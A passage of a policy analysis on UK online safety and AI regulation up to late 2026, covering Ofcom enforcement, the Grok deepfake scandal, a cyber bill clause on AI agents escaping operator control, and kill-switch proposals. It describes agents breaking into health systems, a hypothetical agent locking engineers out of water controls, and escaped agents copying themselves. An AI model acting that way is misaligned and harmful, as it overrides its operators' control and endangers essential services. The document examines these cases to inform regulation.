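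The other dispute concerned end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. Under the bill, Ofcom could order a service to use approved technology to find child abuse images, even in private messages. The messaging apps WhatsApp and Signal said this would destroy the privacy of everybody's messages, and Signal said it would leave Britain rather than comply.

In September 2023 a minister told peers that Ofcom would not require such scanning until it was technically feasible. Parliament left the power in the Act, and Signal stayed in Britain. The episode suggests that a credible threat to withdraw can change what ministers do with a power, even after they refuse to delete it. It doesn't show whether a company will leave over a British law, because ministers backed off before Signal had to choose.

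### A bill that kept growing

The 2021 draft had 141 clauses, and the Act has 241 sections. Much of the growth came from campaigners and MPs who knew the bill was certain to get parliamentary time and wanted their own causes in it.

The draft left out pornography sites that carried no content from users. Ministers added them in February 2022, which revived a plan for age checks that Parliament had approved in 2017 and a later government had abandoned. They added fraudulent advertising that March, after consumer campaigners complained that scammers could pay to reach their victims. The final Act also made it a crime to send unwanted sexual images, to encourage serious self-harm, or to send flashing images to people with epilepsy in order to hurt them. Other late additions covered animal cruelty and posts that promote illegal Channel crossings.

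Most of these changes are easy to defend individually. Together they made the bill longer, with more for Parliament to debate and Ofcom to explain, but each addition also gave another group a reason to want it passed. Almost nobody lobbied on behalf of scam advertisers, whereas the parts that ministers dropped or softened had organised opponents, such as free speech campaigners and messaging companies.

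The Act kept growing after 2023, with Parliament amending it in 2025 and 2026. Ministers also gained the power to extend it to illegal content made by AI without another bill. Graham Smith reports that supporters now find the Act slow and too cautious, while critics complain that it makes platforms delete too much and frightens people who run small forums. He doubts that amendments can fix it, because he thinks its basic design is flawed.

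### How the Act works

The Act mainly covers search engines, pornography sites and "user-to-user" services, where one person can see what another has posted. It applies to services based anywhere in the world if they have a significant number of British users or target them. According to Graham Smith, the government estimated that the Act would cover 100,000 providers worldwide. About 25,000 of them were in Britain, and 80% of those had fewer than ten employees. The Act also applies to forums run by volunteers.

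A provider must first assess how people might use its service to commit crimes, such as fraud or sharing child abuse images, and how likely that is. If children are likely to use the service, it must separately assess the risks to them. It must then take proportionate steps to reduce the risks it found, remove illegal content quickly once it knows about it, and let users report problems.

The Act doesn't list the exact steps for meeting the duty. Ofcom sets them out in codes of practice, which Parliament can reject. A provider that follows a code counts as complying, and one that prefers another method can use it but may have to show that it works. Ofcom can change a code without a new Act. In November 2026, it announced stronger measures against child abuse material in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026).

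To check any of this, Ofcom needs facts that only the companies have. Ofcom explains in an account of how it investigates that firms must by law answer its requests accurately, completely and on time. It can fine a company for not replying, without having to prove that the company's service harmed anybody.

If Ofcom suspects a breach, it investigates, issues a provisional decision, considers the company's response, and then makes a final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of the company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, so the 10% limit applies to companies with more than £180 million in revenue. A company with £50 million in revenue could in theory face a fine of £18 million, or 36% of its revenue, while one with £20 billion could face a fine of £2 billion.

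In the worst cases, Ofcom can also ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to stop dealing with a site, or internet providers to block it in Britain. Ofcom calls these business disruption measures.

### Ofcom against 4chan

4chan is an American message board with no staff or property in Britain and very few rules for what users may post. In 2025 Ofcom sent it a legal demand for its illegal-content risk assessment and details of its worldwide revenue. *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026) describes what followed.

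4chan did not provide the information. In August 2025 it and another forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in Washington, arguing that the demands violated their constitutional rights. In October Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer, plus daily penalties that eventually reached £6,000.

In March 2026 Ofcom moved on from 4chan's missing answers and fined it over the service itself: £450,000 for having no age checks to keep children away from pornography, £50,000 over its risk assessment and £20,000 over its terms of service. This brought its total fines to £546,000. According to Jitendra (2026), in *Tariffs and conditions apply*, the company responded with an AI-generated picture of a hamster and did not pay.

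On 15 September 2026 the American judge dismissed the forums' lawsuit. Ofcom is part of a foreign state, and American law generally protects foreign states from being sued over regulation. The judge wrote that the forums were trying to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield".

The ruling was a limited victory because the judge did not decide whether the British fines violate the First Amendment or whether an American court would enforce them. To collect the money, Ofcom would probably have to go to an American court, where 4chan could raise its free speech argument again. In *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (2026), Preston Byrne, who represents 4chan, reads the opinion as a warning that Ofcom would lose. Byrne is not neutral, but he also quotes Ofcom's chief executive, Dame Melanie Dawes, accepting that Ofcom will at some point have to stop pursuing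 the money if foreign courts obstruct it.

Ofcom could still ask a British court to have 4chan blocked. That would keep many British children off the site, though some would get round the block with software that disguises their location.

### What has Ofcom achieved against foreign companies?

Between March and October 2025, Ofcom opened 21 investigations into the providers of 69 sites and apps, and it credited this work with significant improvements in how services tackle child abuse images (Ofcom, 2025). By the summer of 2026 it had investigated more than 100 services, according to GRC Report's *Ofcom Sets Out Enforcement Approach as UK Online Safety Regime Takes Hold*.

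Ofcom has collected very little money from its fines. In a letter to a Lords committee on 6 October 2026, its head of online safety counted 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million (Griffiths, *Online Safety Act*, 2026). Only two providers had paid, and their fines came to £135,000, less than 2% of the total. Most of the money is owed by companies that are outside Britain or don't state where they are. Nine such companies account for £6.1 million of the fines imposed up to June 2026 (Ofcom, *Freedom of Information request*, 2026).

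Unpaid fines don't always mean that the law failed. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) cites a report that Dawes told MPs four of the sites that had not paid had blocked British users and three had carried on as before. (The report mentions 11 fines, but the letter shows that 11 is the number of providers.) In September 2026 a pornography site introduced age checks as Ofcom fined its owner £730,000 (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom also closed investigations because the providers had taken steps to leave the British market (*Online safety industry bulletin March 2026*, Ofcom, 2026).

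When a pornography site leaves Britain, the result is fairly good for its regulator, since children there can no longer reach the site easily, but a frontier AI company's departure could cause the loss of access that Jonathan Reynolds fears. Four sites did choose to leave, so his prediction has some basis. But they were smaller services, and most had probably never earned enough in Britain to justify the cost of complying.

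The large companies are a better guide to how OpenAI or Google might behave, and the early evidence about them is more encouraging for Ofcom. In February 2026, Ofcom demanded detailed figures from Meta, TikTok and X on how many posts they had removed and how many users had seen harmful content. X called this the most burdensome request it had ever received from a regulator. Instead of ignoring the request, as 4chan had done with one, the companies challenged it in the High Court. They lost on 30 October, as The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026) reports.

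X also changed its service under pressure. Ofcom opened an investigation in January 2026 after people used X's chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of real people. During the investigation, it found an unrelated fault that sometimes let accounts with no proof of age see pornography. X fixed the fault at once, and Ofcom dropped that part of the case without a finding, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The original part, about illegal content, was still open after nine months. A regulator that needs nine months to reach even a provisional decision would be too slow to stop the release of a dangerous model.

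Nobody yet knows whether a very large company would pay a very large fine. Griffiths thinks larger firms are more likely to pay because they usually have British assets that bailiffs can seize. But Ofcom has mostly pursued smaller services so far, and it opened its first formal investigation of Meta only in October 2026. Meta is also challenging in court the revenue that Ofcom uses to set fees and maximum fines. Law360's *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula* reports Meta's argument that Ofcom wrongly gave itself the power to fine at an "unprecedented level of magnitude". The court had not ruled by the end of October. If Meta wins, the threat of a 10% fine could become much weaker.

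Griffiths wants Parliament to close some gaps in Ofcom's powers. Ofcom can't seek a blocking order just because a company hasn't paid, and it can't seek one against a site that has blocked British users but could easily let them back in. An interim order needs nearly as much evidence as a full one. Griffiths suggested that Parliament might let Ofcom order urgent changes itself, with safeguards, because going through the courts is slow.

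Frontier developers with London offices, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, would be much easier to fine than 4chan.

### Objections from Washington

The Trump administration has objected to the Act as an attack on American companies and free speech. Politics Home's *UK Reprimanded Over Social Media Laws By US Diplomats* (2026) reports that on 14 September 2026, the day before the 4chan ruling, American diplomats called British officials to a private meeting at the embassy and rebuked them over the Act and the plan to ban under-16s from social media.

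The dispute has also affected trade. Talks on the Technology Prosperity Deal, which Washington had suspended in December 2025, restarted early in 2026, but the two sides still could not agree on Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules, according to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026). Because the tax was also in dispute, it is hard to say how much the Act alone has harmed Britain.

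Members of Congress have proposed two bills, GRANITE and HOMEFRONT, that would remove the immunity that protected Ofcom in the 4chan case and let Americans sue foreign regulators in US courts over their orders, according to Preston Byrne's summary. GRANITE is before both Houses, but neither bill had become law when Byrne wrote in October.

So far these objections have not stopped Britain from enforcing the Act or adding to it. Ofcom announced its stronger rules on child abuse material two months after the embassy meeting, and ministers kept the ban for under-16s. The British government evidently was willing to annoy Washington for the sake of children's safety, a cause with many angry supporters in Britain. It is unclear whether it would do so for a less popular cause.

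### What could carry over to AI developers?

Ofcom's power to demand information would be the easiest part of the Act to apply to frontier AI. A regulator could require a developer to hand over test results, describe how it contains its agents or report how it uses a model internally, and fine it for refusing. It would not first need to prove the model was dangerous. The High Court has upheld large demands of this kind against three of the world's biggest platforms, but AI companies would probably argue harder about trade secrets.

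Fines based on worldwide revenue would work too, provided the company has assets in Britain. Charging the industry fees to pay for its regulator would also work. A law on AI could leave technical standards to codes of practice and give companies the same freedom to use another method that works.

The Act's risk assessments would be harder to apply to frontier AI. A platform assessing the risk of fraud can use Parliament's definition of fraud and what the police and banks know about how it happens. A developer assessing whether its model might escape human control has no such record. Ofcom can also include in its codes measures that some platforms already use, such as comparing uploads with a database of known abuse images. A code for AI developers would have far fewer proven methods to draw on.

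Other parts of the Act make sense only where there is content and somebody who posts or sees it. Graham Smith describes a triangle of regulator, platform and user, in which the state makes the platform control what the user does. The duties to take down illegal posts, check users' ages and handle complaints all depend on there being a user. This approach fits AI when it produces something for users to share. Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* explains that the Act treats an AI-made picture on social media just like one that a person made. But a model's ability to break into a power company is not a post that anyone can report or take down.

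A law on AI developers would in one respect be easier to pass than the Online Safety Act. The disputes over legal but harmful posts and private messages were about users' rights to free speech and privacy. Requiring a company to test its model before release would raise far fewer questions about those rights, though rules on what a model may tell people could raise them again.

The Act's reach over foreign companies also comes from their British users. An AI law that relied on the same link would not cover a model that its developer still uses only internally. A blocking order can cut off a website, but it can't remove copies of a model that people have already downloaded or stop somebody abroad from using one to attack a British hospital.

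## Which AI rules have passed inside other laws?

While the frontier bill was delayed, Parliament legislated on AI several times by adding clauses to bills about other subjects. Most of these clauses deal with sexual images and illegal material from chatbots. One, which the House of Lords agreed on 26 October 2026, deals with AI agents that escape their operators' control. It is the closest ministers have come to regulating frontier risk, but it will have no effect until the bill containing it becomes law and ministers write regulations under it.

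| Act or bill | AI rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act 2023 | Crime of sharing intimate images without consent, deepfakes included | In force since January 2024 |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Crimes of making an intimate deepfake or asking for one | In force since February 2026 |
| Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Ban on making, modifying or supplying "nudification" tools | Passed in April 2026 |
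| Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Power to amend the Online Safety Act to deal with illegal AI content | Passed in April 2026; works through regulations |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Clause on loss of control over AI agents | Agreed by the Lords; not yet law |

### Sexual deepfakes

In 2015 Parliament made it a crime to share private sexual pictures to cause distress, but the offence excluded pictures that were sexual only because somebody had altered them. Under the Online Safety Act, it has been a crime in England and Wales since 31 January 2024 to share an intimate image without the person's consent, even if the image only "appears to show" them. Making a deepfake of an adult without sharing it was still not an offence.

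Labour had promised to ban the creation of sexual deepfakes. Baroness Owen, a Conservative peer, had already introduced a private member's bill to do this, and ministers put their own version into the data bill, which the Lords nearly brought down over copyright. The data bill created two offences: making a fake intimate image of an adult and asking someone else to make one. Ministers first wanted prosecutors to have to prove that the maker meant to cause distress or get sexual gratification. Owen and her allies successfully argued that lack of consent should be enough.

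The data bill became law in June 2025, but by the end of the year ministers had not brought the new offences into force.

### The Grok scandal

In the last days of 2025, users of Elon Musk's social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or wearing less. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children.

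Many of those images may have been legal, because the law's definition of an intimate image covers nakedness, underwear and sexual acts but may not cover a picture of a woman in a bikini. Plenty of the images went further, though. Sharing those was already a crime, but the law against making them was not yet in force.

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. X limited Grok's image tool to paying users, which Downing Street called insulting to victims, and then said it would stop Grok from undressing real people in places where this was illegal. Liz Kendall told MPs on 12 January that she would bring the offence of making deepfakes into force that week, but it did not take effect until 6 February. Parliament had passed the offence more than six months before the scandal, but it could not be used until ministers brought it into force.

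The scandal also drew attention to a gap in the Online Safety Act. The Act's duties for social media depend on users seeing each other's posts, so X had duties over the images Grok posted there. An image made in Grok's separate app might never be posted or seen by another user. Ofcom said in February that it could not investigate the stand-alone Grok service over the creation of illegal images, because of how the Act applies to chatbots.

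A chatbot that only talks to a single user can fall outside the Online Safety Act, because the drafters were thinking about people who harm each other through a website. Ministers introduced the bill eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Other parts of the Act can still cover a chatbot that searches the web or produces pornography.

### Powers first, consultation later

Keir Starmer promised in February 2026 to close the gap, and ministers used the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already in the Lords. Meakin-Durrant reports that the government took a flexible power to amend the Online Safety Act to deal with AI bots producing potentially illegal content. Ministers did not write a full set of chatbot duties into the bill.

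This is a Henry VIII power, named after the king who ruled partly by proclamation, and it lets ministers amend an Act of Parliament by regulations. Lord Davies of Gower, a Conservative home affairs spokesman, called it "the mother of all Henry VIII powers" and said ministers could now amend the entire Online Safety Act as they wished. That is probably an overstatement, because the power is tied to a purpose. A minister could not sensibly use it to abolish age checks on pornography sites, for example. But many parts of the Act bear on illegal AI content, and Davies was right that Parliament had handed over an unusual amount of control.

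Darren Jones, then Starmer's chief secretary, defended the approach on the BBC, saying the government had given Kendall legal powers "in advance of consulting on the things we might want to change" so that she could legislate without another eight-year wait like the one for the Online Safety Act. Ministers had planned something similar for children's use of social media, taking powers in a schools bill so that they could act quickly on the results of a consultation.

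Governments usually consult and publish proposals before asking Parliament for a law. Jones's method is to go to Parliament first and settle the details afterwards. This makes some sense for chatbots, since almost everyone agrees that they should not produce child abuse images, and the products change faster than Parliament can pass bills. Even the Crime and Policing Act, which had a large majority behind it, took 14 months to pass.

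The drawback is that MPs must also trust future ministers. An Act normally gives such powers to "the Secretary of State", whoever that is, so MPs who trusted Kendall's intentions in April were also giving the powers to Kendall's successors. Kendall left the government within three months, and the new powers did not lapse.

The Act also bans making, modifying or supplying nudification tools, which turn ordinary photographs of real people into fake nudes. Police no longer have to wait until someone uses one. An app that does nothing else is easy to classify, but a general-purpose image model is harder because it can also restore old photographs or design a poster. Chi Onwurah, whose committee covers technology, asked in January whether the planned ban would cover a product like Grok. Frontier models raise the same difficulty on a larger scale, because their makers don't build them for any one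 harmful purpose.

Ministers also used the crime bill to address a legal obstacle to testing AI models. Possessing or making child abuse images is a serious crime, so a developer that checked whether its model could produce them risked breaking the law. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to let authorised testers, such as AI companies and child protection bodies, carry out these checks. Rules for testing models before people misuse them were much of what the frontier bill was supposed to provide, but this amendment permitted testing without requiring developers to allow it.

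### The cyber bill before the AI clause

Ministers introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill on 12 November 2025. It updates rules from 2018 that require operators of essential services, such as electricity and drinking water, to protect their computer systems and report serious incidents. A minister told the Lords, in a debate republished by Westminster Brief, that the bill would also regulate large data centres and companies that manage significant flows of electricity to or from smart appliances. It would also cover large and medium-sized firms that run other organisations' IT. Such firms attract attackers because one break-in can give access to hundreds of customers.

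The bill contained little about AI at first, and several people tried to change that. In a Commons committee on 5 February 2026, the Conservative spokesman Ben Spencer proposed that incident reports should record whether a new kind of failure in a machine-learning system was involved. His wording included failures whose effects somebody had "mitigated or prevented", so it would have covered some near misses (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). Eight months later, Narayan raised the same idea as a possible change to the bill.

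PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, also suggested changes to the committee. In evidence published by UK Parliament, it complained that the bill left out the public sector, creating an "accountability gap". It wanted at least regular reports to Parliament on how well public bodies could withstand an attack. Ministers did not promise to review the exclusion until after the November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

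In August, Baroness Kidron proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the bill's definition of a digital service, alongside search engines, to find out whether the bill covered chatbots. UK Parliament's list of amendments describes this as a probing amendment, a way of making a minister explain what a bill means.

### What does the AI agent clause do?

By October the government had a more pressing reason to act. Australia's prime minister had complained that OpenAI took far too long to reveal that its agents had got into the country's Medicare systems. Narayan said it was "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain would suffer a similar major attack (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*). Ministers proposed their clause on 19 October.

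The clause applies only when "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent compromises a network or information system. Suppose a water company uses an agent to maintain its software, and the agent flags the engineers' accounts as a security risk and locks them out of the pumping controls. The clause is meant for this sort of incident, in which no criminal has attacked the company but it has lost control of an agent that has compromised a system people depend on.

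The clause leaves it to ministers to define in regulations, after consulting industry, what an AI agent is and when somebody has lost control of one. Both are hard to define. An agent that deletes a database because its instructions were ambiguous has, in a sense, done what it was told. If the regulations count every such mistake as a loss of control, regulators will get thousands of useless reports, but if they cover only agents that resist being switched off, regulators may miss most of the early warnings.

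Regulations can also provide for inspections and penalties. For serious breaches of its existing duties, the bill as introduced set a maximum fine of £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The 4% limit applies to companies with a turnover above £425 million, so one with £20 billion could be fined up to £800 million. That version also required organisations to give a first notice of a serious incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72 hours.

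These duties fall on "regulated persons", which can be organisations or individuals. The water company is a regulated person, but building frontier models does not by itself make a developer one. This limits how much the clause can do about incidents like the Australian one. A developer may know from its own records that its agent has broken into a hospital when the hospital has noticed nothing. A duty on the hospital to report the break-in would not help until the hospital found out about it.

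The trigger also seems to leave out attacks in which the attackers keep control of their AI tools. The people who attacked the Department for Work and Pensions used AI, but Andy Burnham did not suggest that it had escaped their control. The bill's ordinary reporting rules could cover such an attack on a power company, but they would not have covered this one because the victim was a government department.

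The government's October package also restricts international sharing of information under the bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to Telecompaper. Lessons from these incidents will therefore not go to some friendly governments, including Japan and South Korea.

### Does it give ministers power over AI companies worldwide?

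Smith thinks the clause would give ministers power over AI developers anywhere in the world. The government, however, says the clause is not a general framework for AI and presents it as a way to understand AI incidents in essential services and stop them from happening again.

*The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith, explains that the organisations the bill adds are covered if they provide relevant services in Britain, wherever they are established. A data centre operator can't avoid the rules by registering in Delaware, for example. Training a language model is not one of the listed services, so that alone would not bring a company under the bill.

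Smith argues that if an energy company or a data centre uses a model, its developer could fall within the bill as a "critical supplier". This is possible, but the bill as introduced sets several conditions. A regulator must consult the supplier and then designate it individually. The supplier must provide goods or services directly to a regulated organisation and depend on computer networks to do so. A failure of those networks must also be able to cause disruption serious enough to affect the economy or daily life.

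An electricity company that buys an agent directly from OpenAI to help balance the grid might well meet these conditions. If it gets the same model inside a software firm's product, its direct supplier is the software firm. Smith also thinks the developers of open-weight models could be covered, but that is hard to reconcile with the word "directly" when a British company has downloaded a free model and has no contract with its developer.

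Designation may have little effect by itself. PauseAI UK complained in its evidence that critical suppliers would face "designation without corresponding baseline duties", so a regulator could designate a company before the law required anything of it. Ministers would have to set the duties in regulations, which could include the compulsory testing that worries Smith.

The official account is therefore a better guide to the clause's purpose, while Smith describes roughly the most a determined minister might attempt with it. A company deciding whether to sell its models to British utilities has to consider both the purpose and the possible use. Ministers could remove much of the uncertainty by publishing draft regulations before the bill passes.

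### The emergency shutdown proposals

Some MPs wanted a power to shut down dangerous AI systems. Alex Sobel, who later introduced the bill to ban superintelligence, proposed this in an amendment to the cyber bill while it was in the Commons. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the power as being for cases of "catastrophic risk" to people's lives, essential services or national security. Under *Alex Sobel's amendment*, regulations could let a minister order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, during "an AI security or operational emergency".

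ControlAI helped with the amendment, and more than ten MPs from several parties supported it. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, it might have put the first legal definition of superintelligence into law: AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Because this defines a system by the disaster it could cause, it would be hard for a minister to decide during an emergency whether the power applies. GPT-6.2 Astra's performance on AISI's cyber range arguably shows the beginnings of an ability to compromise national security autonomously, but there is no agreed test for whether a system can upend international stability.

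MPs passed the bill in June without a shutdown power. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, tried again to add one in the Lords at the start of September. Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* that he called his proposal a "vital safety net" for stopping a runaway system before it could compromise critical national infrastructure. The main criticism in the article is that British firms would still depend on foreign technology.

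The government rejected the idea, arguing that a blocked model would remain available elsewhere. That argument is good if the dangerous system runs abroad, for example in Virginia, but weaker if it runs in a British data centre, where cutting the power would at least stop that copy. If the system were being used to attack hospitals, stopping it for a few hours could be very valuable.

A better objection is that turning off a whole data centre to stop one agent could cut off thousands of customers who have nothing to do with it. The minister said in the Lords that data centres hold everything from NHS patient records to financial systems. Sobel's wording partly deals with this, since a minister could order the shutdown of an AI system and leave the rest of the data centre running. But somebody would have to know which machines the agent is using, and an escaped agent may have copied itself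 to others.

The bill already lets ministers give directions to regulated organisations on national security grounds, so they might be able to tell an electricity company to disconnect an AI agent without a power specific to AI. But even with a kill switch, ministers would need to know what was happening and when to act, and in mid-October Narayan described the government as only "taking the first steps" towards a plan for when AI agents cause serious harm.

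### How much scrutiny did the clause get?

The Lords agreed the AI clause a week after ministers proposed it. On 12 October Narayan had promised to consider proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out. A week is very little time for that, though officials may have consulted some of them privately before the announcement. The formal consultation will come later, with the regulations. Jones had defended the same approach for chatbots, passing the law before consulting on the regulations.

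The clause also came too late for most of the bill's scrutiny. According to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), MPs finished their main debates on 16 June. The Lords committee on delegated powers, which checks whether bills give ministers too much power, reported on 21 July. Ministers proposed the clause in October, so neither the debates nor the committee's report could have covered it.

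That committee had already criticised a power in the bill for ministers to change, by regulations, what their own reports on the cyber rules had to cover. Clement-Jones proposed removing it in an amendment published by UK Parliament. The power that may decide which AI developers face inspections also deserved attention.

Smith wrote that the Lords debate was likely to be the only real chance to examine the clause in either House. MPs must vote on the Lords' changes, but they usually deal with all of them in one short sitting, so an MP with doubts about the AI clause will have a few minutes to raise them.

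### When will the clause take effect?

As of early December, the bill still has to finish its passage through the Lords, win the Commons' agreement to the changes and receive Royal Assent. Ministers must then consult on the AI regulations and get them through Parliament. If this takes 17 months, the time between the Online Safety Act becoming law and its first duties taking effect, the AI clause will not take effect until May 2028 at the earliest.

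Adding an AI rule to another bill by amendment can therefore save a lot of time in Parliament, but much less between the rule's passage and its taking effect. The deepfake offences are a milder example of this later delay. They needed no regulator or technical definitions, but it still took almost eight months for them to get a start date, and it would probably have taken longer without the public anger over Grok.

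Adding AI agents to the cyber bill was far easier for ministers than starting a frontier AI bill and defending it against peers' amendments on copyright. The cyber bill already had a place in the timetable, a majority behind it and rules for reporting incidents. Using it also let the government avoid saying whether it wanted a general law on AI.

An amendment must fit the subject of the bill it joins, which limits the dangers it can cover. The cyber bill is about the security of computer systems, so its AI clause could cover an agent that breaks into a hospital's network. The clause would not apply if a model gave somebody useful instructions for making a biological virus more infectious, because no network would have failed and no essential service would have stopped. AISI tests for both abilities, but ministers who wanted a duty to deal with the second would need another bill.

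Enforcement is also scattered. Police enforce the deepfake offences, Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act, and about a dozen regulators enforce the cyber rules. An agent that causes trouble at both a water company and an airport would involve at least two regulators, which may know little about language models despite knowing their own industries well. They could ask AISI for help, but they would also need the cooperation of the model's developer. The developer could refuse unless a regulator had designated it as a critical supplier.

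## What does the delay show about regulating frontier AI in a law of its own?

Labour's 2024 plan was close to a stand-alone frontier law, covering only the developers of the most powerful models. Ministers might have passed it if they had kept it short and introduced it quickly. Alternatively, a short law about dangers that had mostly not happened yet may always have been the easiest bill for the government to drop.

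### The case for a separate law

A stand-alone law puts duties on perhaps half a dozen companies, while a combined AI law also affects employers who use recruitment software, banks that score borrowers, and copyright holders, all of whom have reasons to amend or delay it. MPs who disagree about musicians' rights can still agree that somebody should check whether a model can hack into a hospital's computer systems.

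The Tony Blair Institute paper of September 2024 defended a narrow bill on these lines. It argued that other AI problems mattered just as much, but that ministers could deal with them by giving existing regulators more money and powers. It added that a frontier bill made sense only as part of a wider plan with dates for the rest, and that ministers should call it a "frontier-AI bill", because "AI bill" would lead people to expect much more. Lord Harper's question in June 2026 about a lost promise of cross-sector legislation showed that this was good advice.

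The paper's contributors included staff from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. Contributing did not mean endorsing every point, but companies that saw the bill as a serious threat would probably not have taken part.

Ritchie also argues that a frontier regulator could appeal both to voters drifting towards Reform UK and to those drifting towards the Greens, although the two parties agree on very little. He cites a 2026 poll in which 79% of the people most hopeful about AI still wanted stronger laws.

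If this side is right, frontier bills should move faster than combined ones and should slow down when somebody adds another subject.

### The case against

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted regulation by who pays for it and who gains. When a few firms pay and each member of the public gains only a little, the firms have a strong reason to fight the law, and few people have much reason to campaign for it. Wilson thought such laws pass when a determined person, whom he called a policy entrepreneur, stirs up public feeling, often with the help of a scandal. Ralph Nader did this for car safety in the United States in the 1960s.

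The people a frontier AI law would help most are those who would otherwise die or lose their savings in some future disaster, and they don't know who they are. A short bill has fewer opponents, but it also leaves out the concerns of unions, musicians and consumer groups, who would otherwise complain if a minister dropped it.

Some critics also object to the substance of a narrow law. In early 2024 the Lords Communications and Digital Committee found that the government's approach had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety, according to SCL, a society for technology lawyers. The committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. That risk is high for a law about six companies that employ most of the experts on the subject. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also thinks a frontier statute would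 not be enough on its own.

This side predicts that a stand-alone bill will be dropped with little notice once its minister leaves the post, and that frontier rules will pass when they are attached to a measure that has its own supporters. Both sides may be partly right, since a bill can have both few opponents and few supporters. In that case, its progress depends heavily on whether someone with the power to introduce it badly wants it.

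### Four comparisons inside Britain

The manifesto promised action on sexual deepfakes and frontier AI in the same sentence, and the different outcomes look like a natural experiment. Ministers legislated on deepfakes within a year of the election but have not introduced a frontier bill. This fits the case against a separate frontier law, because deepfakes have victims who can describe what happened to them, and Baroness Owen was already campaigning in the Lords. But the deepfake offence was far easier to write and didn't depend on American companies, which may also explain the difference.

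The delay in bringing the deepfake offence into force is better evidence. Ministers waited more than six months after it passed, then brought it into force within weeks of the Grok scandal. Difficult drafting cannot explain the wait, because the text was already law. Ministers very probably acted when they did because the scandal had visible victims.

The short bill of 2024 and the combined bill of 2025 allow a more direct test. For nearly eleven months, from the King's Speech to the reported merger with copyright, the short bill was the government's only known plan for frontier developers. Labour had a huge majority, and the companies had already promised much of what the bill would require. The Tony Blair Institute paper, which noted that ministers had so far resisted calls to widen the bill, suggested introducing it in early 2025. Ministers let that date pass without publishing any text,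 so being short and having few obvious opponents was evidently not enough to get the bill introduced.

Merging the bill with copyright measures then lengthened the delay, which is the best British evidence for keeping frontier AI rules separate. But the bill had already stalled, and nobody can say whether it would have progressed on its own.

The Lords agreed the AI clause in the cyber bill in a week, while the frontier AI bill has been repeatedly deferred. Anyone who cares mainly about speed should therefore prefer adding AI clauses to other bills over passing a separate law.

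However, a clause that leaves the details to regulations can go unused. In October, Rough (2026) reported in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, that more than five months after the Crime and Policing Act passed, ministers had not yet used the AI powers it gave them. Ministers could have written a frontier bill in the same way, with one clause letting them set duties on developers by regulations. It too might have passed fairly quickly and then protected nobody until ministers made the regulations. Counting the Acts that passed therefore overstates how well clauses work.

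The Online Safety Act is the hardest of the four for supporters of a short law to explain, because it passed despite covering a very wide range of harms and facing powerful opponents. But it took so long that, by comparison, the frontier bill is not yet late. In December 2026 the promise of a frontier bill was 29 months old, counting from the election. The online safety project reached the same age in March 2020, counting from its green paper, and ministers did not publish even a draft bill for another 14 months.

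But by March 2020 ministers had published two policy papers and named their likely regulator. Bereaved parents would have noticed if a new minister had dropped that plan, whereas the public knew about the plan Kendall inherited mainly from newspapers. The frontier bill has since gained some eminent supporters. In the week before Jonathan Reynolds rejected a law, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, called for testing before release to become the norm, as Constantin reports. The head of a spy agency has influence with ministers but can't run a public campaign against them.

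### Frontier rules that passed abroad

Three laws outside Britain put duties on frontier developers. California and New York each passed a stand-alone law, and the European Union included its rules in a broader AI law.

| | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | AI Act, European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Type** | Stand-alone | Stand-alone | Combined |
| **Who has the main duties** | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Much the same companies | Makers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 calculations |
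| **Main duties** | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, assess risks from internal use, protect whistleblowers | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, have a copyright policy |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
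| **Status in late 2026** | In force since January 2026 | Signed in December 2025, with duties starting in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |

The main element of Britain's short bill was a requirement that companies hand their models to a government tester before release. Neither American law requires this. The two laws are evidence that a legislature can pass a stand-alone law on disclosure, but it is still unknown whether one can do the same for compulsory testing.

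### California's two attempts

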